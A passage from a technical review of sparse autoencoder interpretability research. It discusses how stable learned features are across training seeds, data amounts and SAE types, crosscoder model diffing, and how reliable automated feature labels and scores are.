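The probabilities formed two clusters, one close to 1 and a smaller one close to 0. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if p is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 comparisons, that means at least 91 matches or at most 4. 52.2% of features were stable and 9.8% were unstable. The other 38% were in between, and must have returned roughly 60% to 70% of the time on average for the overall average to be 0.75. Describing the features as two clusters is a useful simplification, but it leaves out this large middle group.

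With a higher cosine similarity threshold, fewer features counted as stable and more as unstable for every type of SAE tested. The ranking of the types by stability did not change, so comparisons between types are more reliable than any single percentage.

Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to the form of the text instead of its meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the explanations for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell from the explanation alone whether a feature was stable with 88% accuracy. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many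 unstable features.

These clues could help someone with only one SAE judge which of its features are likely to return. They are less useful for the 38% in the middle, because the accuracy of 0.88 is for telling the two extremes apart.

### Why published overlaps range from 30% to 94%

Paulo and Belrose cite two earlier papers as showing that SAEs for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents. The percentage comes from Leask and colleagues, who found that 94% of latents had a cosine above 0.7 with some latent in another SAE of the same size. The other paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* by Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), plots nearest-neighbour cosines and concludes that standard SAEs learn similar features with different seeds, but doesn't report the overlap as a percentage.

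| Source | Model | SAE type | Latents | Compared vectors | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Pythia-160M | TopK | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 53% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | TopK | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 8B | TopK | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | ReLU | 768 to 98,304 | Decoder only | 94% |

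Paulo and Belrose suggest that the figure was higher because the earlier SAEs had fewer latents and because they used ReLU instead of TopK. The first reason is doubtful because Leask and colleagues trained eight sizes of SAE, the largest with three times as many latents as the Pythia SAEs. The SAEs of Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 latents, of which about 26,000 were still active after training in the main example.

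The second reason has better support, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same number of latents. BatchTopK, in the table below, is a variant of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
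|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Almost no ReLU features were unstable. This setup closely resembled that of Leask and colleagues, who used the residual stream entering block 8. If "layer 7" in the newer study means the output of block 7, counting from 0, the two groups used the same hook point. The type of SAE therefore probably explains much of the gap between 94% and 42%, although the model, the site and the matching rule differed too. The extra stability came with poorer reconstruction.

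How consistent SAE features are across seeds also depends on the training objective. Braun and colleagues trained some SAEs only to preserve the model's final output, and these learned quite different features with each seed. SAEs that also had to reproduce the activations of later layers were about as consistent as standard ones. The seed in these experiments changed the training text as well as the initial weights, so the test was harder than Paulo and Belrose's.

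The difference between 53% and 42% is harder to explain. EleutherAI's blog post and the later paper describe the same model, number of latents, amount of text, matching rule and threshold. They also give the same average cosines, 0.72 for pairs whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest. Neither explains why the overlap changed. The two comparisons might have used different values of k or different pairs of SAEs, or the researchers might have corrected an error in between. Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, because if latents matched independently of each other, an overlap of 42% among 32,768 latents would have a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points. Paulo and Belrose have released their code and SAEs, so someone could check these possibilities.

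The blog post also reported more overlap between SAEs than the paper did. It found that 35% of one SAE's latents had no counterpart in either of two others, while in the paper the share fell to 35% only after comparison with eight others.

### How much training data a dictionary needs

In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied whether SAEs trained on less data learn the same features. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used the matching rule from Paulo and Belrose, but also reported how often the encoder and decoder matchings agreed regardless of the cosine:

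| SAE type | Activations | Matchings agree | Matchings agree and cosines exceed 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

In the first row, the overlap between the same two dictionaries is either 66.6% or 2.2%, depending on whether the matching rule includes a threshold.

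Reconstruction quality was much less sensitive to the amount of data. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million activations came close to the reference, and those trained on 25 or 50 million were generally very close. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that an SAE has learned reproducible features.

More data doesn't remove the instability completely, either. In the GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable features fell early in training but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. To interpret the 28.9% and 47.3%, we would also need to know how much two SAEs with different seeds overlap when both are trained on 500 million activations. If that overlap were only 50%, the ReLU SAE trained on a tenth of the data would already be close to the highest overlap we could expect.

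It's also unclear whether the smaller runs differed only in their data. Ghosh and colleagues write that they used each activation once and kept the number of optimisation steps the same. These statements are hard to reconcile, because with batches of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the smaller runs had fewer steps, shorter training rather than less varied data could explain some of their low overlap.

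Two of the three matched pairs of latents that the paper lists have the same index in both SAEs (2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). The SAEs had at least 16,384 latents, so if their orders were unrelated, the probability of this for any one pair would be at most 1 in 16,384. The runs may therefore have started from the same initial weights. That would also explain why the algorithm paired the two latents at 2782, which have an average cosine similarity below 0.2 and unrelated labels, one about the word "average" and the other about mathematical formatting. If the runs did share initial weights, the percentages in the table are probably higher than they would be with independent seeds.

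Researchers can test any pair of dictionaries for a shared starting point by counting the latents that match the latent with the same index in the other dictionary. If the orders are unrelated, each of the N latents has a 1/N chance of such a match, so the expected count is exactly one, however large the dictionaries are. A count in the hundreds would be strong evidence of a shared starting point.

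### The seed behind Gemma Scope

A shared starting point may also affect research that uses Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them in private correspondence that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. Google's technical report says the decoder vectors were initialized randomly and the encoder vectors as copies of them, but its description of the procedure doesn't mention the seed.

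If two SAEs had the same seed and dictionary size, latent n probably began with identical vectors in both, whether the SAEs were for layers 5 and 6 or for one layer with different sparsity settings. Their indices could then be related, but too uncertainly to use an index from one SAE to find the corresponding feature in the other.

Training could preserve the resemblance in two ways. The first is that the vectors keep part of their starting direction. Suppose each final vector is

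w × (shared starting direction) + √(1 − w²) × (direction learned in training)

where all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The cosine between the two final vectors is then w². If w is 0.5, the cosine is only 0.25, and reaching 0.7 would require a w of about 0.84. Leftover starting weights alone would therefore produce a match only if the vectors had hardly moved.

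The second way is more plausible. SAE training can end at many different solutions, and the starting weights influence which one a run reaches. The residual stream changes only gradually from one block to the next, so two SAEs with the same starting weights and similar activations may divide those activations in similar ways, while SAEs with independent seeds might not.

This matters for *Mechanistic Permutability*, in which Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) used Gemma Scope to match features between layers of Gemma 2 2B. They paired latents by minimising the squared difference between their weights, after rescaling the weights to account for each latent's activation threshold. A language model then compared the Neuronpedia descriptions of the matched latents. Very few pairs had the same meaning in the early layers, but the number rose after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues concluded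 that features persist over several layers.

Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depends on the shared seed, but some evidence suggests that the seed's effect is limited. Balagansky and colleagues tried pairing each latent with the latent of the same index in the next layer, and the paired latents had very different weights. If the seed had kept most latents in the same order, this pairing should have worked well. Google notes that different training runs did not necessarily see the data in the same order, which would have helped them diverge. A seed common to every layer also can't by itself explain why matching worked much better after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor early results mainly to large differences in L0 between the SAEs for those layers.

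This doesn't rule out an effect on a minority of latents, since an average difference can be large even if several thousand latents kept their places. Counting the matched pairs that have the same index would show whether they did. Finding out how many matches depend on the seed would require retraining one layer's SAE with a new seed and matching it to the neighbouring layer's SAE again.

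## Whether matched features do the same work, and whether training can make them stable

The percentages in the previous section come from comparing the weights of two SAEs. A researcher who steers a model with a feature, or removes the feature, also needs the matching feature in another SAE to have the same effect on the model.

### Removing a feature and its match

Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which represent each patch of an image as a vector. Li paired the features of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm. The SAEs had different seeds, which fixed both their initial weights and the order of their training data. Li then subtracted one feature's contribution at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the model's output, and did the same with the matching feature.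 If δ₁ and δ₂ are the two changes, then

output error = ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / ‖δ₁‖²

with the top and bottom each summed over 500 images. A pair passes this output test if the error is at most 0.25. If the second change points the same way as the first but is half as large, the pair only just passes.

Each row of this table covers 2,560 pairs from five SAEs:

| Model and layer | Latents | Active per token | Both cosines above 0.7 | Pass the output test |
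|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) |

The last row differs from the first in both layer and width. In a preliminary experiment that Li used to design the test, 41% of pairs passed at layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 latents. About half of the difference therefore comes from moving from layer 6 to layer 11, and the rest comes from halving the width. The layer 6 SAEs also had by far the most active latents, which may explain part of their low score.

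The fourth column applies the usual threshold of 0.7 to both the decoder and encoder vectors. No pair below that threshold passed, but 41% of those above it failed at layer 6 of DINOv2, 21% for SigLIP and 11% in the last row. In these results, a shared-feature percentage based on 0.7 is therefore an upper limit on the share of features that do the same work.

Some algebra explains why 0.7 is too low. At the layer where Li removed the features, before any later layer has acted, the error is

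1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder vectors, ρ measures how well the two features' activations agree across tokens, and r is the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first. Even if the activations agree perfectly (ρ = 1) and r takes its best possible value, the error is still 1 − c². A cosine of 0.7 therefore gives an error of at least 0.51, twice the limit, and passing requires a cosine of about 0.87. Later layers can shrink or amplify the difference, but they rarely change the result. The error at the edited layer wrongly predicted the outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

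Very high cosines are much more reliable. Li used the preliminary data to set thresholds of 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. Across the three settings, 2,982 pairs met both thresholds, and only 20 of them failed the output test. But the thresholds also excluded 189 pairs that passed the test.

The test seems sound. None of 9,600 pairs passed when Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed random, and none of 4,608 passed when Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches. However, the share that passes depends on the choice of 0.25 as the limit. At layer 6, a limit of 0.1 would reduce the share from 12% to 7.5%, and 0.5 would raise it to 16%.

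The same percentages may not hold for language models. Li's SAEs were also trained on only 4,000 images (about a million tokens for DINOv2), and Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on little data share fewer features with a well-trained SAE.

### What the unmatched features are

Features that don't reappear contribute little to the reconstruction, as the previous section reported. Gerasimov and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into GPT-2 and found that these features also matter little to its predictions.

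But the unstable features are not just noise, because they occupy a similar region of activation space across runs even though the individual features differ. Gerasimov and colleagues calculated the effective rank of each group, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors uses. It was 59% to 65% of the available 768 for unstable features, compared with 80% to 81% for stable ones. The directions that best summarised one SAE's unstable features also summarised those of other SAEs well.

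The region is still large, at roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of a typical vector's squared length, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable. Part of the gap in effective rank may also be due to there being about a fifth as many unstable features as stable ones, since a smaller set of vectors fills a space less evenly.

Two runs can share a region but no features, and the simplest case is a plane. Since latent activations can't be negative, an SAE needs at least three latents to reach every point in a plane. Suppose run A learns directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, while run B learns 60°, 180° and 300°. Every direction is 60° from its nearest neighbour in the other run, which is a cosine of 0.5, so the overlap at a threshold of 0.7 is zero.

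Both runs can nevertheless reconstruct any point in the plane exactly. Take the point at 30°, at a distance of 1 from the centre:

| Run | First active latent | Second active latent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0°, activation 1.155 | 120°, activation 0.577 |
| B | 60°, activation 1.155 | 300°, activation 0.577 |

The two runs use the same number of latents and the same total activation. If the model's activations are spread evenly around the plane, the runs have the same loss overall, and the starting weights determine which set of directions an SAE learns. If most activations lay along 0°, 120° and 240°, run A could represent each with a single latent, and training would favour its directions.

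Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every SAE, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This confirms that a shared plane can make features unstable, though, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

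A shared plane also doesn't let researchers transfer an intervention on one feature between runs. Run A's direction at 0° is the sum of run B's directions at 60° and 300°, but removing a fixed weighted combination of those two latents can't reproduce the effect of removing run A's latent. The weights would have to be 1 and 2 for the point at 30°, and 2 and 1 for its mirror image at −30°. Only removing all three latents would have the same effect in both runs.

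Li's results are consistent with this. In one experiment, Li replaced each single match with a fitted combination of all the features in the second SAE. In every setting, this succeeded for at most 11 of the pairs that did not meet the 0.7 threshold.

### A useful decomposition or a recovery of real units

Researchers disagree about what the instability means. Paulo and Belrose regard SAE features as a useful way to break up a model's activations rather than a universal list of the units the model computes with. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximation among several.

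Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that appropriate training can produce much the same features every time, and they support this with a theorem about sparse dictionaries. Two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents, if both reconstruct the data perfectly, no two different combinations of up to k latents produce the same vector, and the data include enough combinations. For a dictionary of N latents, the theorem asks for

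k × C(N, k)²

examples, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from N. That is about 940,000 for 16 latents with k = 3, but more than 10³⁶⁰ for 16,384 latents with k = 64, the size used in the GPT-2 experiments.

The theorem therefore can't guarantee anything about real SAEs, which don't reconstruct perfectly either. Its conditions may be much stricter than necessary, though. With only 50,000 synthetic examples and 16 true features, Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

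Another of their experiments shows why low overlap doesn't rule out real units. SAEs with 160 latents, trained on data with 80 true features, matched those features with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched each other with an average of only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, several latents could represent the same true feature almost equally well, and different runs learned different ones. An unstable dictionary can therefore contain a good copy of every real unit, but a researcher with only one run can't tell which latents those are.

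### Consistency as a standard metric

Song and colleagues want papers to report feature consistency routinely. Their metric, PW-MCC, pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarity between the decoder vectors in each pair. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on Pythia-160M scored 0.80.

An average cosine similarity of 0.80 between paired features does not mean that 80% of the features are shared. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1.0 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features would pass a threshold of 0.7. If every pair had a cosine of 0.80, all of them would pass.

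The average also hides large differences between common and rare features. In the same SAEs, the mean cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent, so Song and colleagues recommend reporting the score by frequency. They also asked a language model to rate the similarity of matched latents' labels from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 1.7 for those with the lowest cosines. Latents with similar directions therefore tend to have similar labels, but Li's failed pairs show that they can still have different effects.

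The score of 0.80 is close to a best case, because Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC across three runs. They also found TopK SAEs more consistent than those trained with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The difference may arise because Song and colleagues' L1-trained SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lower an average over the whole dictionary. A consistency score is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which latents the score includes. Reporting dead and duplicate features alongside stability, as the survey recommends, would help.

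Some researchers object that exploratory work doesn't need stable features. Song and colleagues accept this for initial exploration but argue that claims about causes or safety need features whose stability has been measured.

### Archetypal SAEs and their starting point

High consistency can have an uninteresting cause. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found that TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 with different seeds had an average matched cosine of about 0.5. To make them more stable, they required every decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activations:

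D = WC

Here each row of D is a decoder vector, each row of C is a data point, and the weights in each row of W are non-negative and add up to 1. The decoder vectors must therefore lie within the region enclosed by the data. A relaxed version lets each one lie a limited distance outside it. Fel and colleagues reported substantially higher stability, and that the relaxed version reconstructed activations as well as standard SAEs.

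Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the stability comes from the starting point. The practical version uses cluster centres as the rows of C, and these are the same in every run. Training starts with W as the identity matrix, so D = C and the two dictionaries are identical before training.

To separate the constraint from the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs with each alone and with both. In this table, distance is one minus the average matched cosine, so lower is more stable, and R² measures reconstruction:

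| SAE | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 R² | Pythia-160M distance | Pythia-160M R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Standard, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

A standard SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations better. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs random starting dictionaries. The distance between runs, now measured with nearest neighbours, fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For standard SAEs it reached about 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence in this test.

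Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the metric. If the average activation is far from zero, all the cluster centres point partly in that direction and look similar even when they represent different things. The average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36 for Pythia-160M and 0.30 for DINOv2, but close to zero after they subtracted the mean. Fel and colleagues' paper describes standardising the data, which would have solved this, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or library. They subtracted the mean in their own experiments, so this problem doesn't affect the table.

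The reply covers only one class of images (rabbits) and one layer of one language model, with no search for better settings. But Gerasimov and colleagues also failed to get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text. Starting from shared cluster centres is still useful in practice, because everyone who uses them will get similar dictionaries. Publishing a seed has much the same effect, but similarity produced in either way is not evidence that the data determine the features.

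### Penalising the weights

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add a penalty on the SAE's encoder and decoder weights, E and D, to the loss:

λ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their decoder vectors have a fixed length, so in practice the penalty affects only the encoder. Latents that contribute little to the reconstruction tend to shrink to zero, which leaves training with fewer ways to build an equally good dictionary.

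They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and counted a feature as shared if it passed Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. The penalty raised the shared fraction of "alive" latents from under 2% to about 35%, but it also reduced the number of alive latents, from 16,384 to 1,699 with k = 40. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

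As the previous section showed, smaller dictionaries overlap more even without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they have not tested this. Their baseline overlap of under 2% is far below the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found with a larger Pythia model, so the SAE that the penalty improved on may have been unusually weak.

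It is unclear whether the penalty also made steering more effective. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 alive features from each SAE and steered the model with each feature on three prompts. A language model judged whether the output had moved towards the feature's label. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with the penalty, but the 13.0% covers only the 185 features from the penalised SAE that received a valid label. Counting the other 115 as failures would reduce it to 8.0%, which is too close to 6.3% to be clear evidence of an improvement.

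### Pooling features from several runs

Another approach is to train several SAEs and keep the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the decoder vectors from up to 96 SAEs, removed near-duplicates with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, and estimated how often each remaining feature appeared. They used the 16,384 most frequent features to initialise a new SAE, then trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

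The new SAE explained almost as much variance as the original. Its results on SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, were mixed but similar overall:

| SAEBench test | Standard SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a concept with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Label accuracy | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing spurious correlations | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Changing one concept without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

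Other changes that made SAEs more stable generally made their reconstructions worse. For example, HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, raised the share of stable features from 52% to 72% but reduced the explained variance from 0.892 to 0.876. Pooling largely avoids this trade-off, but researchers have to train several SAEs to make one pooled SAE.

Some of the improvement in stability comes from selection, because Gerasimov and colleagues chose features that recur in other SAEs. A stricter test would build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and measure how well they match. The final training made some features less likely to recur, which suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction and that training moves features back towards them.

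### Features that seem exclusive to one model

Researchers also use overlap percentages to compare two models, often a base model and a version finetuned for chat. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on both models at once. Each latent has one activation but two decoder vectors, one for each model, so researchers don't need to match latents between separate dictionaries.

To decide whether a latent belongs to one model, researchers compare the lengths of its decoder vectors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the score

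½ × [1 + (‖chat‖ − ‖base‖) / max(‖chat‖, ‖base‖)]

A latent whose base and chat vectors are equally long scores 0.5, and one with no base vector scores 1. Minder and colleagues call latents "chat-only" if they score 0.9 or higher and "shared" if they score between 0.4 and 0.6. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic set the cut-off for exclusive features at 0.95. The cut-off affects how many features count as exclusive, but the training loss can distort that number more.

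The original crosscoder has an L1 penalty proportional to each latent's activation times the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model.

In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the penalty shrinks to zero a base vector that should only be short. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the latent's activation is fixed at 1. If the penalty is α times the decoder length, the best length for a concept of strength s is s − α/2, or zero if that is negative. With α = 0.6, the length is 0.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The score rises from 0.85 to 1, and the latent is classified as "chat-only" even though the base model has the concept too.

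In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents the concept with different latents in each model. One shared latent with two decoder vectors has the same penalty as two exclusive latents with one vector each, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with identical directions.

To find out how common these errors are, they compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version at layer 13 and measured how well each chat-only latent could explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder were not specific to the chat model, but most of those in a crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on decoder length, were specific to it.

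Minder and colleagues supported this result with an intervention. They split the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from each crosscoder into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half, added each half's contributions separately to the base model's activations, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. With BatchTopK, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions early in a response, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half. However, even a correctly identified chat-only latent may not represent a new concept, because a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new contexts.

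In preliminary work on Claude models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated contexts. They suggest this happens because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models, so an exclusive one has to combine several concepts to be equally useful. Reserving about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents for shared features, and penalizing those latents much less, made the exclusive features easier to interpret. It did not explain why the two models had almost the same number of them.

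BatchTopK crosscoders can also miss real differences when the finetuning is narrow. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) presents a variant that found latents with a causal effect in all ten finetuned models tested, while two BatchTopK crosscoders each found them in only four. The paper reports this as a 60% rate of "false positives", though a missed difference is normally called a false negative.

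## How labels, scores and top-K lists change with the sample

Two researchers who download the same SAE have the same dictionary, so differences between training runs don't affect them. They can still disagree about what a feature represents, how well a label fits it and which features matter most for a topic, because these judgments depend on the texts they use.

### Writing and scoring a label

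A language model (the labelling model) often writes a feature's label from example texts. A scoring model, which may be the same model, then uses the label to predict how the feature behaves on a set of texts. The label's score measures how accurate those predictions are.

Van der Ben and colleagues compared four such scores:

| Score | Task for the scoring model | Calculation | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
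| Simulation | Predict how strongly the feature activates, from 0 to 10 | Correlation with the real activations | 0 |
| Detection | Pick out the texts that activate the feature | AUC | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature | AUC | 0.5 |
| Purity | Rate how clearly each text expresses the labelled concept | Average precision | Share of texts that express the concept |

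AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose the scoring model classifies ten texts that activate a feature and ten that don't. If it accepts six of the activating texts and wrongly accepts three of the others, it is right on 60% of the first group and 70% of the second, and the AUC is the average of the two, 0.65.

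To calculate purity, the researcher ranks the texts by the feature's activation. For each text that expresses the concept, they work out what share of the texts down to that rank express it, then average these shares. If the concept appears in the texts ranked 1, 2 and 4, the purity is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or 0.92. The same label can score differently on purity and detection, since a label so broad that it fits every text would have a perfect purity score but a detection score of only 0.5.

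Researchers knew before SAEs became popular that the choice of texts can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. A neuron's top sentences could suggest one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another.

Top examples also leave out a feature's weaker activations. Earlier work that van der Ben and colleagues summarise found that labels written from top examples are concise and specific but don't cover everything the feature responds to. Labels written from a sample of the whole activation range can be too broad.

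### The intraclass correlation

To measure whether features keep their scores when the pipeline changes, van der Ben and colleagues use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose a researcher scores four features using one random draw of texts, then scores them again using a second draw. Here are two possible outcomes:

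| Feature | First draw | Second draw, stable case | Second draw, unstable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| S | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With two draws, the usual estimate of the ICC is

(B − W) / (B + W)

where B is twice the variance of the features' average scores, and W is the variance of a feature's own two scores, averaged over the features. In the stable case, B is 0.113 and W is 0.005, so the ICC is 0.92. In the unstable case, B is 0.033 and W is 0.065, so the ICC is −0.32. A true share of variance can't be negative, but the estimate can be. A value at or below zero means that the scores contain no detectable lasting difference between features.

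The average score is 0.6 in every column, so the two cases would look the same in a paper that reported only averages. Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC of at least 0.75 is good, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and anything lower is poor.

### Four changes to one pipeline

The study used SAEs from layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Apertus-8B Instruct, a Swiss multilingual model. Each experiment covered up to about 250 features per model and changed one part of the pipeline:

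- **Text corpus:** the Pile (the mixed collection on which both SAEs were trained), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and GitHub code, with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each.
- **Random draw:** five draws of ten texts from the 100 that activated each feature most strongly.
- **Labelling model:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** the original label and three paraphrases of it.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. Each cell of this table gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus:

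| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Labelling model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing a label had little effect on any score except the fuzzing score. Changing the texts had a much larger effect, and every ICC in the first two rows is poor.

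The low values for random draws are the most worrying, because an arbitrary draw should not affect which features look interpretable. One Pythia feature received almost the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in all five draws. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The label hardly varied, so the texts used for scoring must have caused most of that change. Comparing labels is therefore not a substitute for repeating the scoring.

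The small number of texts may explain much of the noise in the simulation score. Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as predicting a value for each token, but their published prompt is for predicting one number per text. If the score is a correlation over ten texts, it will be very imprecise. For ten pairs of unrelated numbers, the correlation has a standard deviation of 0.33, and the simulation scores within a single draw had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35.

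### Top-10 and top-20 lists

Researchers often use scores to choose which features to study or steer with, so van der Ben and colleagues also compared lists of the highest-scoring features. This table gives the lift of the Jaccard index, which is 1 when lists overlap only as much as random ones would. Each cell again shows Pythia, then Apertus:

| Score | Draws, top 10 | Draws, top 20 | Wordings, top 10 | Wordings, top 20 |
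|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.8 / 1.0 | 1.4 / 0.9 | 28 / 44 | 12 / 15 |
| Detection | 2.1 / 1.0 | 1.8 / 1.8 | 43 / 44 | 19 / 22 |
| Fuzzing | 6.2 / 4.5 | 3.8 / 2.7 | 9 / 12 | 10 / 7 |
| Purity | 1.7 / 2.2 | 1.4 / 1.3 | 43 / 30 | 21 / 19 |

For simulation, the ten best features in one draw were no more likely than any others to be among the ten best in the next. Two such lists usually had no features in common. Across paraphrases, by contrast, a lift of 43 means that the top-10 lists shared about nine features, since the highest possible lift was about 50. (For top-20 lists it was about 25, which is why the last column has lower values.)

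Ties make the detection lists harder to interpret. With ten positive texts, ten negative ones and yes-or-no answers, the score can change only in steps of 0.05, so many features must have had the same score. How the software breaks ties then determines which of them make the list. This may be why the two labelling models produced Pythia detection scores with an ICC of 0.75 but top-10 lists that shared only one feature.

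### Averages that hide the instability, and averages that don't

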